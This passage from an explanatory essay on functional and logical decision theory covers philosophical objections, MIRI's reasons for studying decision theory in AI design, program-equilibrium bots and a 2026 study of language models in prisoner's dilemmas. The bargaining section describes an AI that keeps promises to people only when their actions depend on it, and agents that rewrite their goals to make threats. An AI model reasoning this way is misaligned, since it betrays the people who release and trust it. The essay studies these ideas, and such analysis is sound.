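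Demski replies that the choice should be judged by the prior, meaning the probabilities that define the problem before anyone sees a bomb. By those probabilities, agents who would take Left nearly always do better. He thinks objecting after the bomb has appeared is like calling a good bet irrational because it lost. The comparison is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost can't recover the stake, whereas this agent can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who has lost but could leave without paying, and the two sides disagree about whether such a gambler has any reason to pay.

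MacAskill also argues that the prior is a poor guide in ordinary life. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski agrees, and the theory gives the same answer, because the policy that is best by the prior already uses such evidence, as it did with the balls drawn from the urn.

Demski adds that Bomb is described as almost never happening, so an FDT agent gives it almost no weight when choosing a policy. That reply doesn't help with a case from Bentham's Bulldog. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those who would painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. Under FDT, a person who has been awake for thirty years should cut off her leg. Her situation is not improbable, since most people who wake up will face it. The case has the same structure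 as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000, so it is awkward for anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay simply because payers get rescued.

Another commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that Bomb is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it takes Left, and a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. UDT then recommends Right, since her response to a bomb had no influence on the prediction. UDT recommends Left only if the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

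In that version, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. The commenter argues that if she cares only about herself, she should take Right. A simulation loses nothing by taking Right, since it ends as soon as it chooses, and a real person saves her life. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considers this a problem for applying UDT to humans. Bentham's Bulldog says we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent would know she wasn't the simulation. But if she could act on that difference, the simulation would no longer predict what she does.

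Before opening her eyes, even a selfish agent would want to commit herself to taking Left. If LDT is a theory of commitment, it is easier to understand why an agent who had committed herself would take Left. But that reading gives an agent who never made the commitment no reason to take Left. Anyone who adopts it also leaves the act to ordinary decision theory, and so largely concedes MacAskill's distinction between good acts and good agents.

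### Blackmail and Procreation

Schwarz objects to FDT with a case called *Blackmail*, which doesn't involve simulations. An agent has done something that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and she will never be in this position again. Under FDT, she should refuse, because blackmailers rarely bother people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane because the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

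A similar example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how accurately the blackmailer must pick his victims for FDT to recommend refusing. He demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000. If he always blackmails people who would pay, and blackmails refusers by mistake with probability *e*, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose *e* × $1,000,000 on average. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. Above 0.1%, she pays. (The paper says she pays at 0.011%, presumably a slip for 0.11%.) If he demands only $1 and threatens the same loss, the threshold falls to one in a million, so FDT recommends paying all but the most reliable blackmailers. Schwarz accepts that the answer depends on the error rate, but his objection requires only one case in which FDT recommends refusing.

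Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. But he explains differently why refusing to submit can be an advantage. Someone who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse under CDT, and a prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as her own will cooperate. If he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would choose one who follows CDT and cares about others. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise. One of his readers objects that this confuses goals with strategies. The objection has some force, because almost any theory will give good results if we can adjust what its followers want.

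In Schwarz's second case, *Procreation*, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and is happier.

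The result depends on giving both men an FDT father. If each man's father follows the same theory as his son, the CDT father probably has no children, so few CDT agents are born to benefit from not having children. FDT agents are born and are miserable, but they prefer this to not existing, so FDT does better in that comparison. Still, a man deciding whether to have children already exists, and it is hard to see why he should make himself miserable for the sake of a decision his father has already made.

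### Which counterfactuals are correct?

These objections assume that CDT describes what would really happen. If box B is empty, an agent who takes only box B gets nothing. Arbital replies that no alternative worlds exist for us to inspect, so no fact makes causal counterfactuals the correct ones. CDT and LDT use different rules for imagining a different choice, and calling LDT's counterfactuals false because they differ from CDT's assumes that CDT's are correct. An LDT agent calculates her choice differently, but she doesn't believe that taking only box B physically causes it to be full.

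Schwarz answers that the English sentence "If you took only this box, you would get a million" is false on its natural reading when the box is empty, and that how well one-boxers do in the long run doesn't affect what the sentence means. He allows that it may have another reading on which it is true if the predictor is very reliable. LDT's defenders can keep Arbital's argument if they take Schwarz's advice and speak only of supposing a different output. They then need some other reason to prefer that supposition, and the argument from results is the obvious candidate.

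Arbital offers another argument. An agent's supposition about the act she performs can be checked against what happens, and CDT can get it wrong. Suppose two-thirds of people take one box in Newcomb's problem, and a CDT agent therefore gives box B a two-thirds chance of being full. She expects about $667,667 from taking both boxes, but when she takes them she nearly always gets $1,000.

The mistake can cost her money. Suppose she must pay 50% tax on her winnings unless she pays a $900 fee in advance. If she expects to find the million two-thirds of the time, paying the fee and taking both boxes looks best to her. But the box is almost certainly empty, so she usually leaves with $100, when she could have had $500 by taking both boxes without paying the fee.

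### Death in Damascus

A CDT agent can avoid this mistake by noticing which way she is leaning and updating her beliefs about the box before she chooses. But in other problems, this updating makes her choice unstable. In the standard example, which Gibbard and Harper discussed in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus, hears that Death is coming for him tomorrow, and flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him.

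*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) turns the story into a series of decision problems. In the first, the agent values her life at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has already chosen a city based on a perfect prediction of her choice, and she survives only if she is in the other one. CDT recommends fleeing if she expects to stay, and staying if she expects to flee. On Joyce's version of CDT, she deliberates until neither option looks better, which happens when she is 50.05% confident of staying. If she then chooses at random with those odds, she flees almost half the time, and loses $1 without escaping Death. An FDT agent supposes that Death's prediction changes with her choice, so she concludes that she will die in either city and stays to save the dollar.

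The second problem comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Fleeing is now free, and for $1 the agent can buy a random coin that Death can't predict. Using it to choose a city gives her a 50% chance of survival, and without it she is certain to die. But a CDT agent treats Death's location as fixed, so she values at least one of staying and fleeing at $500 or more. She values using the coin at only $499, so she turns it down. This is stronger evidence against CDT than Newcomb's problem, because the agent knows that she will die without the coin. Soares and Levinstein allow that an agent following some other version of CDT might buy it.

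They designed the third problem, *Death on Olympus*, to apply to every standard version. The agent can go to Damascus or Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies there, she talks with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. Her payoffs are:

| The agent goes to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
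| Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, going to either city pays more than climbing, so an agent who follows CDT never climbs. But Death will be wherever she goes, so she gets nothing in either city and $500 on Olympus, and under FDT she climbs.

A committed two-boxer may not be persuaded by this, since she has already rejected the same reasoning in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz says he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a problematic verdict. EDT also recommends buying the coin and climbing Olympus, so these problems count against CDT but not against EDT. Soares and Levinstein rely on the XOR blackmail to argue for FDT over EDT.

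### Reception among academic philosophers

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear, often argued badly and neglected earlier work. It didn't mention David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* or Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", both of which FDT closely resembles. He says his disagreement with FDT was not the reason for his criticisms, since published papers rarely convince him either. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the paper had already gone through one round and the editors rejected it.

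Schwarz also questions Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's *representation theorem* covers FDT. The theorem derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from more basic constraints on preference and belief. According to Schwarz, it assumes that when an agent supposes an act, she is certain, under that supposition, that she performs it. But in Blackmail, an FDT agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing concludes that she probably never gets the chance to refuse.

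FDT reached a leading journal in 2020, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a later version of the 2017 paper. Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher, but publishing the argument didn't lead him to accept FDT. Bentham's Bulldog first counted him as the only academic decision theorist who accepted it, then corrected the number to zero. That is one blogger's impression and not a survey, though MacAskill also reports that academic decision theorists don't take the theory seriously. One-boxing has more academic support than FDT. EDT's defenders recommend it, and in 2012 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should too.

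## Why MIRI thought this mattered for advanced AI

MIRI's researchers wanted to know how to build an AI more capable than people without causing a disaster. They argued that nobody can build such a system reliably without understanding what a good decision is. They mostly argued for gaining this understanding, rather than for giving the system LDT, though some of their arguments also count against building an AI that follows CDT.

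Soares and Fallenstein begin with the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, to evolve an oscillating circuit. It produced a makeshift radio instead, which used the tracks on its circuit board to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. A test in simulation would not have revealed this. A very capable AI will also meet situations that its programmers neither tested nor imagined, and a bad decision at a critical moment could be catastrophic. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the programmers need a theory of why the system's way of choosing is good.

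A satisfactory decision theory would define the best available action exactly, even if no computer could run the definition. The obvious way to define it is to work out what would happen after each possible action and pick the best. For a deterministic program, which will take only one of those actions, this requires saying what would happen if it took one of the others. How to do that is the unsolved problem of logical counterfactuals.

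An AI is also more likely than a person to face Newcomblike problems, because others can copy or read its code. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy.

In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger denies that MIRI's aim was to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He compares decision theory to probability theory. Without probability theory, someone might still use trial and error to build a machine that reasons well about probabilities, as evolution did with humans, but they would be "flying blind". They couldn't tell in advance which designs were promising or find the root cause of a fault. Bensinger also quotes Soares, who describes the whole AI problem as finding an action that scores highly on a function from actions to how good the universe would be. On that description,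 decision theory is needed to choose the right function.

Not everyone at MIRI wanted an AI to follow LDT. In the 2021 *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant said, half joking, that people might prefer to build tools that are not updateless. He also partly believed that an updateless form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, but that a real reasoner who naively pretends to be ideal is heading for catastrophe.

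### A CDT agent that can rewrite itself

Soares and Fallenstein argue against leaving decision theory to an AI that can improve its own code. They say an AI that starts with CDT would abandon it, but not for a good theory.

Arbital gives the example of a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and may face Newcomb's problem at 9am. If the predictor will scan the agent's program at 8am, the rewrite will affect what she finds, so the agent wants its successor to take one box. If she scanned it at 6am, the rewrite cannot affect the scan, so the agent wants its successor to take both boxes. It wants this even though a good predictor could tell from the 6am scan how it would rewrite itself, and would leave box B empty.

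The rewritten agent also cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma with a clone made after 7am, but defects against one made earlier. LDT's defenders call the resulting theory "Son-of-CDT". An agent that follows it acts like an LDT agent on correlations that arise after the rewrite and like a CDT agent on older ones.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the harm that the older correlations could do with a case they call *Retro Blackmail*. A researcher has stolen an AI's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million. He can perfectly predict the AI's behavior from the code, and he releases the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Before he decides, the AI has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. If the original code shows that the AI will do this, he won't release the virus.

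A CDT agent turns down the rewrite because it treats the researcher's prediction as independent of what it does now. If it expects him to release the virus, it concludes that becoming an agent that refuses to pay would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. It might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. It also wouldn't have protected itself before the theft, since its original code was already fixed by then. For MIRI, this meant that the theory an AI starts with matters, because self-improvement will not necessarily correct it.

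MIRI also considered a decision theory defective if it lacked reflective consistency, meaning that agents who followed it would choose to replace it. In Arbital's example, a CDT agent who expects Newcomb's problem pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her if she takes box A. Once the predictor has left, she would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away. An LDT agent pays neither fee, because she already intends to take one box.

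Some causal decision theorists accept all this but see no reason why the best choice should be the same at 7am and 9am, since the agent can affect a later scan at 7am but can't affect the boxes at 9am. Like MacAskill, they distinguish the best program to install from the best act to perform. Arbital sets out this reply and rejects it, but concedes that reflective consistency is not enough to make a theory good. For example, an agent using "Alphabetical Decision Theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, would choose that theory over both causal and logical decision theory.

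A CDT agent's wish to make commitments also doesn't show that it wants to become an LDT agent. Such commitments might seem to create selection pressure towards LDT, since agents who make them do better and so become more common.

In a comment under *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni replies that a CDT agent commits itself only where the commitment causally influences what others predict. Where it has no such influence, as in a one-off counterfactual mugging, LDT agents pay and get nothing in return, so selection would work against them. The self-modification argument is therefore more convincing as a warning to programmers about Son-of-CDT than as proof that CDT is irrational.

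### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and leaves the other with nothing. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz pointed out that a program could compare the other's code with its own and cooperate if they match. But this method fails to produce cooperation if the two programs' code differs even trivially.

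A more flexible program, *FairBot*, cooperates if the other program would cooperate with it. If FairBot checks this by running the other program, two FairBots will simulate each other forever. The version that works instead searches for a proof, in a fixed system of arithmetic T, that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

It might seem that two such FairBots could equally well both defect, each for want of a proof about the other. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Write C for "FairBot cooperates with its copy" and Prov(C) for "T proves C". Because the two programs are the same, C describes the move of each, and FairBot's code guarantees that C holds if and only if Prov(C) does. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if Prov(C), then C", then T proves C. The proof goes as follows:

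1. A technique of Kurt Gödel's gives a sentence L that T can show to be equivalent to "if Prov(L), then C".
2. If T proves L, it also proves "if Prov(L), then C". It can check its own proof of L, so it proves Prov(L) as well, and therefore C. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if Prov(L), then Prov(C)".
3. FairBot's code gives "if Prov(C), then C". Together with step 2, this gives "if Prov(L), then C".
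4. That is the sentence equivalent to L, so T has proved L, and it can also prove Prov(L).
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give C.

Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. But FairBot also cooperates with *CooperateBot*, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot gets $2 when it could safely have had $3. Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues corrected this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) with *PrudentBot*. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. For the second proof, it may assume that T is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

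Proof-based decision theory extends this method to other problems. Soares and Fallenstein give the agent a list of policies and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, the agent looks for a proof that some policy would lead to it, and adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. In Retro Blackmail, the best outcome is to lose nothing. The agent can't prove that paying leads to that outcome, but it refuses to pay because it can prove that refusing does, since the researcher makes the prediction by running the same algorithm.

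No computer could run this procedure in full, since it would have to determine when no proof exists. The procedure also fails where the agent can't be certain of the outcome, and it can give absurd advice about other programs. If a program always returns "Low", arithmetic proves that it never returns "Medium". Anything follows from a false assumption, so the procedure can also prove that returning "Medium" would lead to the best outcome, and may recommend it. The procedure doesn't make this mistake about itself. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, it would adopt that policy at once and contradict the proof, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent.

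These results show that mutual knowledge of code can support cooperation, but they are weaker evidence for LDT. As DiGiovanni points out, AIs can cooperate by making their moves depend on each other's code without following LDT. A CDT agent choosing which program to submit has a causal reason to submit PrudentBot, because the other program will read it. But if a FairBot has already read an agent's code and moved, CDT recommends defecting, while LDT recommends cooperating.

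### Bargaining and threats

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Bargaining is harder because there are many possible agreements and each side prefers different ones. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A human who knows that her opponent is a UDT agent able to simulate her writes 9. Because the agent is the better predictor, it foresees this and writes 1, which leaves it with $1 and her with $9.

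Arbital discusses a similar problem, the Ultimatum Game. A proposer offers a responder part of $10, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing. So if an LDT agent plays a CDT agent and each knows the other's code, the LDT agent gets $9 in either role. But if two LDT agents each insist on $9, both get nothing.

Arbital's suggestion is that a responder who thinks $5 is fair should accept any offer of at least $5, and accept a lower offer *q* with probability

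p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

For a $4 offer, this is (5/6)^1.01, or about 83%. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so she expects about $4.99 (Arbital gives $4.98), slightly less than the $5 she could have had by offering half. Lower offers are worse for both:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
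| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

Under this rule, the proposer gains nothing by offering less than the fair share, and two agents who disagree slightly about what is fair will still usually reach a deal. If the responder instead refused every offer below $5, a proposer who sincerely thought $4.99 was fair would leave both with nothing. But the rule takes the fair share as given, and nobody had derived that share from more basic principles when Arbital's page was written. Sincere disagreement can also still prevent a deal. If the proposer believes $4 is fair and offers it, the responder refuses about one time in six, and both get nothing.

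Threats raise the same difficulty. Arbital adds a third move to the prisoner's dilemma, a nuclear strike that costs both players $100. One player demands that the other cooperate while she defects, and threatens to strike if he refuses. If he gives in, she gets $3 and he gets nothing. If he instead cooperates with probability 98.8% and strikes with probability 1.2%, her expected payoff is 0.988 × $3 − 0.012 × $100 = $1.76, which is less than the $2 she would have received from mutual cooperation.

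This way of resisting is expensive, though, because a victim who receives the threat anyway expects to lose $1.20, and might prefer never to have learned of it. A deterrent this small may also fail if the blackmailer can profit from enough other victims who give in. Everyone could instead ignore threats, but they would then need a definition of a threat that nobody can evade. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that it truly enjoys nuclear strikes, and then ask for payment not to carry one out. DiGiovanni's post adds that even updateless agents have an incentive to make their decisions depend less on one another's, which can leave them with incompatible demands.

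LDT doesn't make an agent generous, either. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates whatever PrudentBot does. Similarly, an AI with its own goals has a reason to keep a bargain with people only if what they do depends on whether it will keep its side. People who release an AI without being able to tell whether it will honour a promise are in CooperateBot's position, because their decision to release it doesn't depend on whether it will.

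### Messier procedures and different values

MacAskill ends *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by asking what to code into an AI. He expects the answer to be "far messier" than EDT, CDT or FDT, for the same reasons he doubts FDT as a procedure for people. This is a good objection to programming an AI with LDT, but a weaker one to MIRI's stated aim. Soares and Fallenstein say they want to know what a practical algorithm should approximate, and are not looking for the algorithm itself. MacAskill's point still leaves it unclear how much an ideal helps if real systems have to depart from it in ways the theory doesn't describe. Garrabrant's warning about pretending to be an ideal reasoner suggests that this worried people at MIRI too.

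Soares and Fallenstein consider having the AI work out which theory humans would choose if they had longer to think, in case nobody finds the right one in time. But the programmers would first have to trust the AI to make that decision well. Even an AI that starts with CDT also needs some way to identify its own actions in a detailed model of the world.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes keeping CDT and changing what the agent values, which also works with the payoffs above. An agent who cares about the other player's money as much as her own compares totals. Cooperating gives a total of $4 rather than $3 if the other player cooperates, and $3 rather than $2 if the other player defects, so she cooperates under CDT. Schwarz thinks evolution may have solved such problems in a similar way, by giving people concern for others and a vengeful streak that makes them poor targets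 for blackmail.

This proposal would work without any account of logical counterfactuals, which is a considerable advantage. But the agent in this example cooperates even with someone she knows will defect, and gets nothing, whereas PrudentBot would defect. To get the benefits, a designer would also have to change the goal they wanted the AI to pursue, and an AI that values revenge could be dangerous for other reasons. The proposal doesn't settle the problem of threats either, because altering one's values to gain a bargaining advantage is exactly what makes a threat hard to define.

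### How language models respond to similarity

Today's language models learn their behaviour in training, and nobody writes a decision theory into them. Their makers can still test how they choose when told that another player resembles them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) put nine models in a single prisoner's dilemma, gave them a score between 0% and 100% for their similarity to the other player, and collected ten answers for each decision.

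With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its answers, but never at a score of 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

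The models' written reasoning suggests that the ones that cooperated did so mainly for their own benefit. They rarely mentioned the players' joint welfare, but often argued that similar players would choose alike. Some treated the score as the probability *s* that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth 2*s* dollars and defecting $1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason as CDT does, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it could not influence.

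Kundu and colleagues also report that Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 found that more capable models were more favourable to EDT, a trend Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues first identified in 2025. Neither result shows that models are moving towards LDT in particular, because EDT and LDT both recommend cooperating with a close enough copy. A test to distinguish them would need a case such as the XOR blackmail, where EDT recommends paying and LDT recommends refusing.

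The results also give reason to doubt that the models were applying any decision theory consistently. Some cooperated less when the score measured how different the players were instead of how similar. Three cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were random noise.
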